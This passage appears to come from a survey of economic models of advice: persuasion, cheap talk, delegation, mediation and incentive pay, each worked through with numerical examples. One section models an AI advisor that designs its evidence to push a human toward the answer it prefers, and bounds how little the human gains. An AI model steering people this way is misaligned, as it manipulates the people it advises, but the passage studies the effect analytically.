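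The example also predicts that a lobby will fund either completely honest research or none. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that industry-funded studies nevertheless often seem to favour the industry. They suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that the lobby may be able to distort results afterwards, or that real payoffs may differ from those in the example.

### When closer goals bring less information

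The gap can also narrow from the learner's side. Suppose the judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 40% likely, because she minds wrongful convictions somewhat less than wrongful acquittals. Her goal is now closer to the original prosecutor's, and he can incriminate 45 of the 70 innocent defendants instead of 30. If she required 75%, he could incriminate only 10. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that closer alignment always benefits the advisor but can make his evidence either more or less informative. The advisor gains more from informing a more responsive learner, but he may also need less information to sway her.

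A learner can gain if the advisor doesn't know how strong the evidence must be to convince her. Suppose the prosecutor thinks the judge is equally likely to require a 50% or a 75% probability of guilt. Evidence that reaches 50% incriminates 60 defendants but has only a half chance of convincing the judge, so it yields 30 convictions on average. Evidence that reaches 75% incriminates 40 defendants and convinces the judge in either case, so he chooses it. A judge who requires only 50% then convicts just 10 innocent people, and her loss falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

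*The comparative statics of persuasion* (Curello and Sinander, 2024) identifies the changes in an advisor's payoff that lead him to reveal more. It assumes that only the learner's average estimate of the state matters, so the advisor's payoff is a curve over that estimate. He is willing to spread her estimate across a range if, over that range, the curve stays on or below the straight line joining the curve's endpoints. Roughly, a change in his payoff never leads to strictly less informative evidence if every range that met this condition before the change still meets it afterwards. If some range no longer meets it, he reveals strictly less for some prior.

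Adding a fixed multiple of the learner's payoff to the advisor's meets this condition. Information can't hurt her on average, so her payoff curve bends upwards, and adding it makes his bend upwards more. Curello and Sinander prove that the condition also holds for any change that makes his payoff a convex function of his old payoff and hers, increasing in both. In general, meeting the condition guarantees only that the new evidence won't be strictly less informative than the old, because it could be more precise about some states and vaguer about others. The new evidence will be at least as informative if there are only two states, or if the advisor's original payoff curve satisfies a demanding restriction on its shape, which S-shaped and bell-shaped curves do but curves with two separate peaks don't.

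The result can fail if the advisor cares less about further gains to the learner as she does better. Suppose a product is worth 1 to half of all buyers and 0 to the rest. Each buyer has an alternative, and the seller knows only that its value is below m with probability m², for any m between 0 and 1. If he cares only about sales, he tells each buyer whether the product suits her, because half of all buyers then buy it instead of a quarter. This also raises buyers' average payoff from 0.71 to 0.83, although those who learn that the product doesn't suit them expect only 0.67. Now suppose the seller also cares about buyers who expect less than 0.71. He gives each unit of their shortfall 20 times the weight of a sale, and almost no weight to gains above 0.71. He then reveals nothing, because the truth would leave half of all buyers expecting only 0.67. The average payoff therefore stays at 0.71.

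### An AI advisor that wants one answer

In Yachbes and Tardos' bit-guessing model, the AI's goal is to get the human to guess 1 as often as possible, and it also commits to its rule in advance. With a single bit that is 1 with probability 0.3, the problem is the same as the prosecutor's, and the human gains nothing from the advice. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the same is true for any number of independent bits. If the bits are correlated, the human may gain, but her expected payoff is at most 3/2 of what it would be without advice.

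The proof compares the AI's payoff with the human's. Let n be the number of bits, p the probability that a given bit is 1, P the sum of p over all bits, and M the sum of min(1, 2p) over all bits. The AI's expected payoff is at most M, because the human guesses 1 only when she thinks it at least as likely as 0. Without advice, she expects to guess R₀ = n + P − M bits correctly.

The human gets one point for each bit she guesses correctly, and the AI gets one point for each bit she guesses to be 1. Their combined points for a bit are never more than 1 plus the bit's true value, so their expected payoffs add up to at most n + P. The higher the payoff the AI can guarantee itself, the lower the maximum payoff the human can expect.

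The AI can guarantee itself at least (M + P)/2. It draws a second string at random from the prior and shows the human both strings without saying which is real. Wherever at least one string has a 1, she thinks a 1 at least as likely as a 0, and guesses 1. A bit is 1 in at least one string with probability 2p − p², which is never less than half the sum of p and the smaller of 1 and 2p. Adding up over the bits gives (M + P)/2. The AI's best scheme must do at least as well, so the human's payoff is at most

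n + P − (M + P)/2 = (n + R₀)/2.

She can always get at least half the bits right without advice, so n is at most 2R₀, and the bound is at most 3R₀/2.

This limits her gain but doesn't guarantee any. Full knowledge would give her n correct guesses, so the bound means she always misses at least half of what the AI's knowledge could be worth to her. The limit is tighter when the bits are weakly correlated. If every string is at least 95% as likely as it would be with independent bits, she gains at most 0.05 correct guesses per bit.

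Yachbes and Tardos also construct a six-bit example in which correlation between the bits helps the learner. She expects 3.1 correct guesses without advice and 3.9 with it, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. If the bits were independent with the same probabilities, the AI could get her to guess 1 for 5.8 bits on average, but the correlations limit it to 5. The highest possible ratio is unknown but lies between 39/31 and 3/2. The model has only one AI, so no competing advisor can force it to reveal more information.

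### How much commitment the results need

All of these results assume that the advisor can't alter or hide what the evidence shows. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption for certain settings. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, medical journals require researchers to register trials before enrolling anyone, and a buyer who tries out software sees the result for herself. The equilibrium outcomes are the same even if the advisor can hide results, as long as the learner knows what study he ran and can verify whatever he discloses, because she can treat silence as bad news. Laboratory experiments have tested how people use commitment, and theorists have studied advisors who can commit only partly.

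In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) suppose that the learner can't see how the advisor rates each case but can see how often he gives each rating. Employers, for example, may know what share of a school's students get an A. The advisor can secretly change which cases get which rating as long as the totals stay the same.

In one example, 30% of a dealer's used cars are good. A buyer gains 1 from a good car and loses 1 from a bad one. The dealer gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and nothing from keeping a bad one. With full commitment, he would pass all the good cars and 3/7 of the bad ones, the same shares as in the prosecutor example. But if buyers see only that 60% of cars pass, he gains by failing the good cars and passing an equal number of bad ones instead. He would have a reason to make such a swap under any informative rating, so buyers ignore the ratings and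 buy nothing. The dealer loses three-quarters of his expected payoff. The buyer loses nothing, because the original ratings were worthless to her.

A school with the same share of good students has no reason to make this swap if it gains 2 from placing a good student and 1 from placing a weak one. In the prosecutor example's terms, the school has λ = ½ and the dealer has λ = −1. By Lin and Liu's results, a prosecutor whose λ is zero or more does not need full commitment, so the step at λ = 1 remains when the judge can see only how often the evidence incriminates people.

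The learner's loss in the standard example also remains zero, at least if the state takes finitely many values. An advisor who must send each report the right share of the time can exaggerate one state only by understating another. If he swaps two reports whose states are a distance d apart, his combined loss rises from 2b² to 2b² + 2d². A learner who can check only that his reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1 can therefore avoid the entire b/3 loss she would have under cheap talk. However, she needs many reports to check this, and a saver who gets advice once doesn't have them.

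Such a record can also discipline the advisor over time. In *Persuasion for the long run*, an advisor faces a series of different learners and cares about his public record for accuracy. If learners see all past feedback, sustaining persuasion often requires punishments that cause losses, even when learners can monitor accuracy perfectly. If they see only coarse summary statistics, as is common online, the advisor can do as well as he would with full commitment, without added losses.

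In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) study an advisor who commissions a report and, with some probability, can influence its contents. They find that raising this probability can benefit the learner and can make the advisor's payoff drop suddenly.

Both effects appear in a simple example. A fund is equally likely to be good or bad, and a saver should put all of her money into a good fund and none into a bad one. She can invest all, half or none of it, and her loss is the squared distance from the right share. So she invests everything if the chance that the fund is good is at least ¾, and half if it is at least ¼ but below ¾. Her advisor wants her to invest as much as possible. If he designs the reports but can't tamper with them, he does best with 120 funds by labeling 45 good and 15 bad ones "strong", and 15 good and 45 bad ones "fair". She invests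 everything in the strong funds and half in the fair ones, and her average loss is 0.25, the same as without any reports.

Now suppose he can secretly rewrite one report in three, and she knows it. He changes all of these to "strong", so 20 good and 20 bad funds get that label. To bring the share of good funds among those called "strong" back up to ¾, he must make the other reports completely honest, calling 40 good funds "strong" and 40 bad ones "weak". Her loss falls to about 0.17, and her average investment falls from 75% to 67%. Moderate distrust helps her because the advisor has to make up for it with more honest evidence. But if he can rewrite slightly more than a third of the reports, even complete honesty in the rest can't persuade her to invest everything. She then invests half every time, and her loss jumps back to 0.25.

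### Learners who can't always say yes

A limit on the learner's own choices can have a similar effect. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) gives the example of a professor who writes glowing references for two former students and declines to rank them. When the hiring committee says it can interview only one, he admits that one is a bit stronger. He would like both to get interviews, but if only one can, he prefers the stronger one.

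With two states and two actions, a tighter limit provably never hurts the learner if two conditions hold. The limit must still allow her to act correctly if she knew the truth, and for each action, the advisor must prefer the state in which that action is right. A prosecutor with λ between 0 and 1 meets the second condition, since he would rather see a guilty person convicted than an innocent one. If the judge may convict at most 40 of every 100 defendants, the prosecutor uses 30 of those convictions on guilty people and only 10 on innocent ones, and her loss falls from 0.3 to 0.1. With a limit of 30%, it falls to zero. Between 30% and 60%, each percentage point off the limit reduces her loss by 0.01, even though the prosecutor's motives haven't changed.

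The result doesn't hold for advisors who prefer the wrong matches, as the used-car dealer does. Su and colleagues give an example in which a limit leaves such an advisor's learner slightly worse off. The result can also fail with three states, even if the advisor is partly aligned. In their three-state example, limiting the learner to taking the advisor's favourite action at most half the time lowers her expected payoff from 3 to about 2.83. Without the limit, he recommends that action in the first two states and reveals the third. With the limit, he can no longer recommend that action every time the second state occurs. He mixes some of those cases with the third state to get her to take his next-favourite action, so she can no longer always tell when the third state has occurred.

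## What delegation models predict when the advisor decides

Under delegation, the learner commits to letting the advisor choose the action and gives up the right to change it afterwards. In the standard example, she loses b², where b is the advisor's bias. When b is small, this is far less than the roughly b/3 she would lose by listening to his advice and then deciding for herself. She loses even less if she rules out the highest actions and lets him choose freely among the rest.

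### Handing over the decision

An advisor who is free to choose takes the action x + b in every state x, so the learner loses b², all of it from loss of control. A saver whose advisor has a bias of 0.05 has five percentage points too much in the fund and loses 0.0025. If she kept the decision and relied on cheap talk, she would lose 0.0159.

Ottaviani compares the two arrangements at every bias. If talk divides the states into N intervals, it costs the learner more than delegation does by

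1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 4)/3,

which is positive whenever N is at least 2. Delegation therefore beats talk whenever talk could tell her anything. It also beats having no advice until b reaches 1/(2√3), or about 0.289. Between 0.25 and 0.289, she should let the advisor decide even though she couldn't believe a word he said. He prefers this too, since he gets his ideal action in every state.

Delegation works only if the learner can't take the decision back. Suppose an advisor with a bias of 0.05 invests 45% of a saver's money. If she knows his bias, she can work out that the right share is 40%, and she would like to take the extra 5% back out. If she could, he would have invested more to begin with, and the exaggeration would escalate as it does in cheap talk. Alonso and Matouschek (2007, *Relational delegation*) study a learner who can commit only partly, and derive the extent of her commitment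 from an endlessly repeated relationship.

### How large a conflict is too large

Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* extends the comparison beyond the standard example. The learner prefers delegation to talk unless the conflict is too large relative to her uncertainty about the state. According to Ottaviani, this holds for convex, symmetric losses and fairly general distributions of the state if the constant bias is small enough.

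With squared losses, a learner who delegates loses b² whatever the distribution of the state, and one who decides without advice loses the variance of the state on average. Delegation is therefore better if she is uncertain enough that the state's standard deviation exceeds b. The standard deviation is 0.289 in the standard example, so a saver who has no idea how much to invest does better by delegating to an advisor with a bias of 0.1. If she already knows that the right share is between 40% and 60%, the standard deviation is only 0.058. She then loses 0.0033 on average by investing half and 0.01 by letting the advisor choose.

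Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain Dessein's result by the fact that a bias distorts communication an order of magnitude more than it distorts a delegated decision. The difference doesn't depend on squaring the losses. If each party's loss is the distance from their ideal action, then with a bias of 0.01 the learner loses 0.01 under delegation and about 0.047 under talk. With the kinked payoffs that Dilmé studied, a tiny bias removes a third of the value of talk, but the learner would lose almost nothing by delegating.

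Dessein also found cases in which the learner does best to hand the decision to an intermediary. Suppose b is 0.3 in the standard example. Talk is then useless and leaves her with a loss of 0.0833, while full delegation leaves her with a loss of 0.09. She could instead delegate to an intermediary with a bias of 0.15, who consults the advisor before deciding. The intermediary's bias differs from the advisor's by 0.15, which is small enough for the advisor to credibly say whether the state is above or below 0.2. The intermediary takes the average state in that interval and adds 0.15. The learner loses 0.0433 from lost information and 0.0225 from lost control, or about 0.066 in total.

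An intermediary may also know more about the advisor than the learner does. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who doesn't know what a junior official wants, and a senior official who does. The minister may do best by giving the senior official full authority rather than trying to control the junior one directly.

### Setting a cap

Full delegation lets the advisor overshoot even when the state is near 1 and his ideal action is higher than anything the learner could ever want. Suppose she forbids actions above some cap c. He takes x + b in states below c − b and the cap in all higher states. Her expected loss is

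b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

Its slope with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², so the best cap is c = 1 − b, and her loss is

b² − 4b³/3.

The cap binds in states between 1 − 2b and 1, whose average is 1 − b. The learner would choose 1 − b herself if she knew only that the state was in that range, so she has no loss of control there. Her loss is b² in each of the other states, and the information that the cap suppresses adds 2b³/3 to her expected loss. With other distributions, the best cap also equals the average state in the range where it binds.

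With a bias b of 0.2, the saver should let her advisor invest anything up to 80%, which reduces her loss from 0.04 without a cap to 0.0293. For biases up to ½, the best cap reduces the loss by a fraction 4b/3, so it helps little when the bias is small. When the bias is ½ or more, the best cap is ½, the advisor always chooses it, and the saver's loss is 1/12, the same as with no advice.

Unlike full delegation, a cap requires the learner to know something about the bias, but small mistakes add little to her loss. When the bias is 0.2, she loses 0.031 if she sets the cap at 0.9, which would be the right cap for a bias of 0.1, and 0.0317 if she sets it at 0.7.

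Holmström posed this problem in 1977. Goltsman and colleagues credit Melumad and Shibano (1991) with showing that the cap is the best rule without randomness, and prove that random rules can't improve on it either. Suppose the learner lowers the average action by a small amount δ in all states from 0 to θ, where the advisor currently gets his ideal. This would tempt the advisor to claim a higher state, so she has to make the outcomes of higher claims riskier. The lower actions reduce her expected loss by at most 2bδθ, while the added risk raises it by at least (2 − θ)δθ. When b is at most ½, the increase is larger than the reduction.

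Randomness may help a learner who doesn't know how likely each state is and wants the best guarantee against the worst possible distribution. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) and *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) both derive randomized rules for this problem, such as a cap drawn at random.

### Why a veto can backfire

Dessein found that reserving the right to reject the advisor's choice typically makes the learner worse off, unless the conflict between their goals is extreme.

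Suppose b is 0.1 and the advisor proposes an action, which the learner can accept or reject in favor of a default of 0.5. When the state is near the middle of the range, she prefers the default to his ideal action. At 0.55, for example, he wants 0.65, but she prefers 0.5. If she accepted modest increases such as 0.7, he would propose them in this state too, so in one equilibrium she rejects every proposal between 0.5 and 0.9. When the state is between 0.6 and 0.8, he therefore proposes 0.9, which is more than he wants but just acceptable to her. Her loss is 0.0153, compared with 0.01 if she gave up the veto.

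The default makes a large difference. If it is 0.9 instead of 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which she accepts his ideal action whenever the state is below 0.8 and otherwise falls back on the default. This gives the same actions as the best cap. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, attribute the general result to Mylovanov (2008), who showed that a learner with a veto can get the best possible outcome if she chooses the default carefully. When the conflict is extreme, even a default of 0.5 limits her loss to at most 1/12, because she can always reject everything.

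### When a cap is the right restriction

Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, work out when the learner should allow an unbroken range of actions. Their condition, which *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) applies to a regulator's problem, uses a quantity they call the backward bias. In state x it is

T(x) = F(x) × [advisor's ideal action at x − learner's average ideal action over states up to x],

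where F(x) is the probability that the state is at most x. If T bends upwards throughout the relevant range, the best set of permitted actions has no gaps. When the advisor always wants more than the learner does, she has no use for a lower limit, and the range becomes a simple cap.

In the standard example, T is x²/2 + bx, which bends upwards whatever the bias b. If the advisor's ideal action is αx plus a constant, T is (α − ½)x² plus a term proportional to x. It then bends upwards only if α is above ½, which means the advisor wants the action to change by more than half as much as the state does.

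When the slope of the advisor's ideal is below ½, the saver can gain by forbidding middle choices. Suppose an overcautious advisor's ideal is ½ + 0.2(x − ½), so he always wants her to invest between 40% and 60%. He has no bias on average, and the two agree when the state is ½. If he can choose freely, she loses 0.0533. If she allows only 25% and 75%, he picks whichever is closer to his ideal. His choice reveals which half of the range the state is in, and her loss falls to 0.0208. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) gives conditions for a milder version, in which the advisor may choose from a low range or a high range but from nothing in between.

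Alonso and Matouschek show that their condition for an unbroken range holds when the two parties' preferences are close enough. In an earlier paper, they found that a cap is best for any smooth distribution of the state when biases are small. So the cap is fairly robust for decisions about a single quantity.

When an advisor chooses two quantities, a separate cap on each may not be the learner's best rule. Suppose he sets spending on two projects, the right amount for each is independently uniform between 0 and 1, and he wants to spend b more than the learner on each. If b is ½ or more, separate caps leave him no discretion, and her total loss is 1/6. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that a limit on total spending is best in this range. With a limit of 1, he always spends the full amount, and he divides it as she would because his bias is the same for both projects.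 Her loss is then 1/12 however large the bias. For smaller biases, the best permitted set is more complicated, and no convex set (one that contains every mixture of its members) is optimal. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) finds that if the parties agree along enough dimensions, the learner should leave the advisor unconstrained along all of those dimensions.

### Mediators and noisy messages

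A learner who won't give up the decision can still improve on plain talk by making the messages less reliable. Myerson (1991) gave an early example in which a player sends news by a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in just one of two states. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state, but otherwise he can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. This uncertainty lets the players communicate when they couldn't with a reliable messenger.

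*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) adds noise of this kind to the standard example. With a small probability, a random message replaces the advisor's, and the learner can't tell when. At b = 0.1 without noise, talk supports two intervals with a cut at 0.3, and the learner's loss is 0.0308. If one message in 126 is replaced, three intervals become possible, with cuts at 0.04 and 0.32, and her loss falls to 0.03.

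The improvement depends on how the advisor uses the available messages. He reserves one message for the middle interval and another for the top one, and in the lowest interval he picks at random from all the rest. A stray message is almost certainly one of the rest, so the learner reads it as "low". One in six of the "low" messages she receives is a stray, so she responds with 0.1 instead of 0.02, the midpoint of the lowest interval. An advisor in state 0 wants exactly 0.1. Noise thus makes an advisor who wants higher actions more willing to admit to a low state.

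The noise also has drawbacks. If the learner had the three intervals without errors, her loss would be 0.0280. Losing some messages raises it to 0.0285, and being unable to tell which messages are strays raises it to 0.03.

Goltsman and colleagues prove that no form of talk can do better than this. Their result covers mediators, neutral third parties who hear the advisor in private and recommend an action that the learner is free to reject. Let ℓ(x) be the advisor's expected loss in state x and y(x) the average action there. If he can't gain by imitating nearby states, then

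ℓ′(x) = −2(y(x) − x − b).

Averaging ℓ over all states gives a second expression for his expected loss, which is also the learner's loss plus b². Because she always chooses her best estimate of the state, the average action is ½, and the average of action times state is ⅓ minus her loss. Putting these together gives

loss + b² = ℓ(0) + b − 2 × loss,

and therefore

loss = [b(1 − b) + ℓ(0)]/3.

The learner's smallest attainable loss is b(1 − b)/3, and she reaches it exactly when an advisor who sees the lowest state gets his ideal action. Under plain talk with b = 0.1, the lowest action is 0.15 and his ideal is 0.1, so ℓ(0) is 0.05² = 0.0025 and her loss is slightly above the minimum. At biases of 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on, plain talk gives him his ideal action in that state, so noise can't help. A mediator can improve on plain talk only by randomising, because the advisor could relay or withhold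 information himself.

Mediation helps little when the bias b is small, because the learner's loss of b(1 − b)/3 is close to the b/3 of plain talk. It helps more when b is between ¼ and ½, where plain talk conveys nothing. At b = 0.3, the right amount of noise lowers the learner's loss from 0.0833 to 0.07. Mediation also beats full delegation whenever b is above ¼.

### Two rounds of talk

The learner and the advisor can sometimes do without the mediator. Krishna and Morgan (2004) had them talk twice, with a lottery in between. In their example with b = 0.1, the advisor first says whether the state is above or below 0.2. If it is below, the learner chooses 0.1. If it is above, the lottery ends the conversation with probability 4/9, in which case she chooses 0.6. Otherwise, he says whether the state is above or below 0.4, and she chooses 0.7 if it is above and 0.3 if it is below.

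An advisor who sees a state of 0.2 wants 0.3. Saying "above" could get him 0.3, but it could also get him 0.6. If the probability of 0.6 is 4/9, he is indifferent between this gamble and the certain 0.1 he gets by saying "below", so he willingly says "below" in lower states. The learner's loss is 0.03, the same as with the best mediator.

Neither party can rig the lottery if both contribute to it. For example, they could each name a number from 1 to 9 at the same moment, add the two, and end the conversation if the remainder after dividing the sum by 9 is one of four agreed values. If either picks at random, the other can't influence the result.

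Goltsman and colleagues show that two rounds can match mediation when b is at most 1/8, but that no fixed number of rounds can when b is between 1/8 and 1/2. In that range, an advisor who sees one of the highest states that lead to the lowest action would have to accept an action far below his ideal, so he would rather claim a higher state. More talk can still help there. Krishna and Morgan found another informative equilibrium that exists for biases up to about 0.354, well beyond the point where a single message becomes useless.

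### The arrangements compared

The table shows the learner's loss in the standard example under each arrangement. It uses the most informative equilibrium for talk and the best versions of mediation and the cap. "Committed evidence" means Bayesian persuasion.

| Bias b | No advice | Talk | Mediation | Full delegation | Capped delegation | Committed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0833 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
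| 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0 |

At a bias of 0.01, the choice between talk and delegation affects the learner's loss far more than the choice of whether to cap the advisor's decision. At 0.3, the cap is essential, because full delegation leaves the learner worse off than having no advisor.

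The advisor ranks the arrangements differently from the learner. At b = 0.2 he loses nothing under full delegation, 0.021 under the cap, 0.04 if he commits to telling the truth and 0.101 under talk. So he would commit to telling the truth if the alternative were talk, but not if the learner were willing to let him decide.

With squared losses and a constant bias, the learner's loss is b² under full delegation and zero under committed evidence, whatever the distribution of states. The figures for talk, mediation and the cap depend on the assumption that all states are equally likely. The ranking of talk and delegation depends more on what actions are available and what each party knows than on this assumption.

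### Yes-or-no decisions and informed learners

Garfagnini and colleagues find that talk is at least as good as delegation when the only choice is to accept or reject a project. In their model, the project is either good or bad, the advisor sees an imperfect signal of its quality, and he gains more than the learner does from accepting a good one.

Suppose 40% of loan applications are good. A good loan earns a bank 1, and a bad one costs it 1. A loan officer sees a score between 0 and 1, with density 2s for good applications and 2(1 − s) for bad ones. If the bank saw the scores, it would approve applications scoring above 0.6 and earn 0.16 per application. An officer who gains an extra 0.5 from each good loan wants to approve those scoring above 0.5. If the bank lets him decide, it earns 0.15 per application. It earns the same if it only asks for his recommendation, because two-thirds of the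 loans he recommends are good and so it follows his advice.

In this example, talk and delegation are equivalent until the officer's extra gain reaches 5. If it is 9, he recommends every loan with a score above 0.13, and most of these are bad. The bank then does better to ignore him and reject every loan. Its loss relative to knowing the scores is 0.16, compared with 0.22 under delegation. Small exaggerations don't undermine the officer's advice here as they do in the standard example, because he can say only "accept" or "reject" and so can't report a slightly higher number.

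Talk is clearly better than delegation when the learner has information of her own. Garfagnini and colleagues compare it with a form of delegation in which she sees her own signal first, decides the clear cases herself and leaves the rest to the advisor. A yes-or-no recommendation that she follows only in the unclear cases gives the same result, and richer messages improve on it. Requiring both parties to agree before a project is accepted works less well than either talk or delegation, because the advisor is more willing to vote for weaker projects when he knows that she may still reject them.

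## What contract models predict when the advisor is paid

Commissions can widen the gap between an advisor's goal and a learner's, while penalties for bad advice can narrow it. In the standard model of incentive pay, a client loses little from a small mismatch between what she values and what she pays for, provided she sets the pay rate well. She can lose much more if paid work draws effort away from unpaid work, or if a seller pays her advisor without her realising it.

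### Paying for an imperfect score

Baker and Budde both use a linear model that goes back to Feltham and Xie (1994). A client can't verify her advisor's effort or what it is worth to her, so she pays him a salary plus s for each point on a score. He divides his effort among several tasks, and an effort of aᵢ on task i costs him aᵢ²/2. As in Gibbons's example, f lists what a unit of effort on each task is worth to her, g lists what it adds to the score, and θ is the angle between the two lists.

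A further unit of effort on task i earns the advisor sgᵢ and costs him aᵢ, so he stops at aᵢ = sgᵢ. The pay rate therefore determines how hard he works, but not how he divides his effort. The surplus is the value of his work to her minus its cost to him, which equals

½|f|² − ½|a − f|².

The ideal is a = f, which gives a surplus of ½|f|². Any other list of efforts costs half its squared distance from f. By changing the pay rate, the client can move his efforts only along the line through g. The point on that line closest to f is |f| sin θ away, and the pay rate that leads there is

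s = (|f|/|g|) cos θ.

The surplus is then cos²θ times the ideal, so the share lost is sin²θ. The learner bears the whole loss, because she sets the advisor's salary just high enough for him to accept the job.

Suppose she values only research, but the score rises equally with research and with writing long reports. The angle is 45 degrees, and the best pay rate is ½. He does half a unit of each task, which gives her a value of ½ at a cost to him of ¼, so the surplus is ¼, half the ideal.

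The best pay rate falls as the angle θ grows. If the client instead pays |f|/|g|, the best rate for a perfectly aligned score, the share lost is 2(1 − cos θ).

| Angle θ | Share lost at the best pay rate | Share lost at the unadjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 3% | 3% |
| 30° | 25% | 27% |
| 45° | 50% | 59% |
| 60° | 75% | 100% |
| 90° | 100% | 200% |

For small angles, the loss grows with the square of the angle, much as it does with b² under full delegation. Failing to adjust the rate adds little to this loss. Beyond 60 degrees, the unadjusted rate is worse than no incentive pay, because the advisor's effort costs more than it is worth.

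### Risk, limited liability and gaming

The sin²θ formula assumes that the advisor doesn't mind risk. If he does, a noisy score makes incentive pay more expensive. Budde shows that the surplus is then the ideal multiplied by cos²θ and by

|g|² / (|g|² + rσ²),

where r measures his dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. If rσ² equals |g|², a perfectly aligned score yields half of the ideal. The client would do better with a noiseless score that is 30 degrees out of line, which yields 75%.

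The formula also assumes that the advisor can pay for his job. With a perfectly aligned score, the best pay rate gives him the full value of his work, so the client profits only if he pays her a fixed sum in advance. If he has no money and his salary can't be negative, her best response is to halve the pay rate. Without noise, she then gets ½cos²θ of the ideal, so she loses half of it even when the angle is zero. Thiele, in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, finds that when the advisor has limited funds and the existing score is badly enough aligned, the client should leave improving the score to a supervisor.

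A client who knows how an advisor can game the score can treat gaming as another worthless task and lower the pay rate. She is at greater risk if she doesn't know. Suppose she believes the score measures only research, so she pays the advisor 1 per point and charges him ½ to take the job. She expects one unit of research and a gain of ½. If writing long reports raises the score just as easily as research, he does one unit of each and collects 2. She gets research worth 1 and loses ½ overall. In models where he can also deplete things the score omits, her loss may have no limit.

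An advisor who earns a bonus only above some threshold may also game the contract by taking pointless risks to reach it. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) finds that linear pay is the most profitable contract if the agent can add noise to his output at no cost, is risk-neutral and has limited liability. This gives some support to the linear model, though it doesn't make the score any better aligned with the learner's goal.

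### Why weak incentives can be best

In the basic linear model, an advisor neglects a task that the score leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study the more damaging case in which tasks compete for the advisor's attention. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking because the tests don't measure them.

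Suppose a teacher who doesn't mind risk would do some tested and some untested work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula sets the best bonus for a unit of tested work at its value minus the value of the untested work it displaces. If both are worth 1 per unit and an extra unit of tested work displaces half a unit of untested work, the best bonus is ½. At that rate, if untested work is worth more than twice as much as tested work, the formula gives a negative bonus, which is a penalty for tested work. The teacher could avoid the penalty by letting scores fall, so it may be best to pay no bonus, even if the tests measure their part of the job perfectly. If teaching one kind of skill makes the other easier to teach, the bonus should be above 1.

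The loss can also jump as soon as there is any bonus. Suppose a home contractor's punctuality can be measured but his attention to detail can't, and he finds an hour equally tiring whatever he spends it on. Up to a point he enjoys working, so for a fixed wage he will put in some hours and divide them as the homeowner asks. Even a tiny bonus for punctuality would lead him to spend all his time on that. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, a fixed wage is best, even if he is neutral towards risk.

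Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same argument to explain why incentives inside firms tend to be weak. They note that fast-food franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically received no incentive pay. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant's long-term value bears the loss, so strong sales incentives are safer for a franchisee than for an employed manager. Employers can also put easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and pay strong incentives only in the first.

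A bias in the agent's own motives can offset the bias in his pay. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) considers investors who want both profits and social impact, where impact is harder to measure. Their best choice may be a manager who cares more about impact than they do, because they can then give him strong profit incentives without distorting how he divides resources. Measuring only his motives or only his pay would therefore overstate the gap between his goal and theirs.

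### When a seller pays the advisor

In the models so far, the person who designs a bad contract is the one who loses from it. But many financial advisors earn commissions from the companies whose products they recommend.

Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *How (not) to pay for advice*, consider a customer choosing between a basic and a premium product. The advisor knows the probability q that the premium product suits her better. He earns a commission t if she buys it, and he loses ρ if she ends up with the wrong product. This loss could be a fine, lost business or his own concern for her. Recommending the premium product gives him t − (1 − q)ρ on average, and recommending the basic one gives him −qρ. He therefore recommends the premium product when q is above

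½ − t/(2ρ).

An unbiased advisor would recommend the premium product if there were at least a 50% chance that it was right for the customer. A commission lowers this cutoff, and the bias depends on the size of the commission relative to ρ, which measures how much the advisor minds giving bad advice. Ottaviani's formula k/λ for the saver's advisor has the same form. With a commission of £200 and a ρ of £800, the cutoff falls to 37.5%.

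If q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the commission eliminates a share (t/ρ)² of what his knowledge could add to the suitability of her choice. That is about 6% for a £200 commission and 25% for a £400 one. At £800 or more, he always recommends the premium product, so his advice is worthless. A small commission causes little loss because it changes his recommendation only when the two products are almost equally suitable. Doubling ρ cuts the loss to a quarter, so liability and reputation can reduce it substantially. But ρ is an expected cost, so it is lower for an advisor who can hide unsuitable sales.

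If two sellers pay the same advisor, only the difference between their commissions biases the advice. In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011), sellers with equal costs pay equal commissions, so the advice is unbiased however high the commissions are. If one seller has lower costs, it pays a higher commission and the advice favours its product. Making commissions public lowers both, but lowers the lower-cost seller's more. This can reduce efficiency if the advisor cares a lot about suitability, because the lower-cost seller then already sells too little.

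### Customers who don't anticipate the commission

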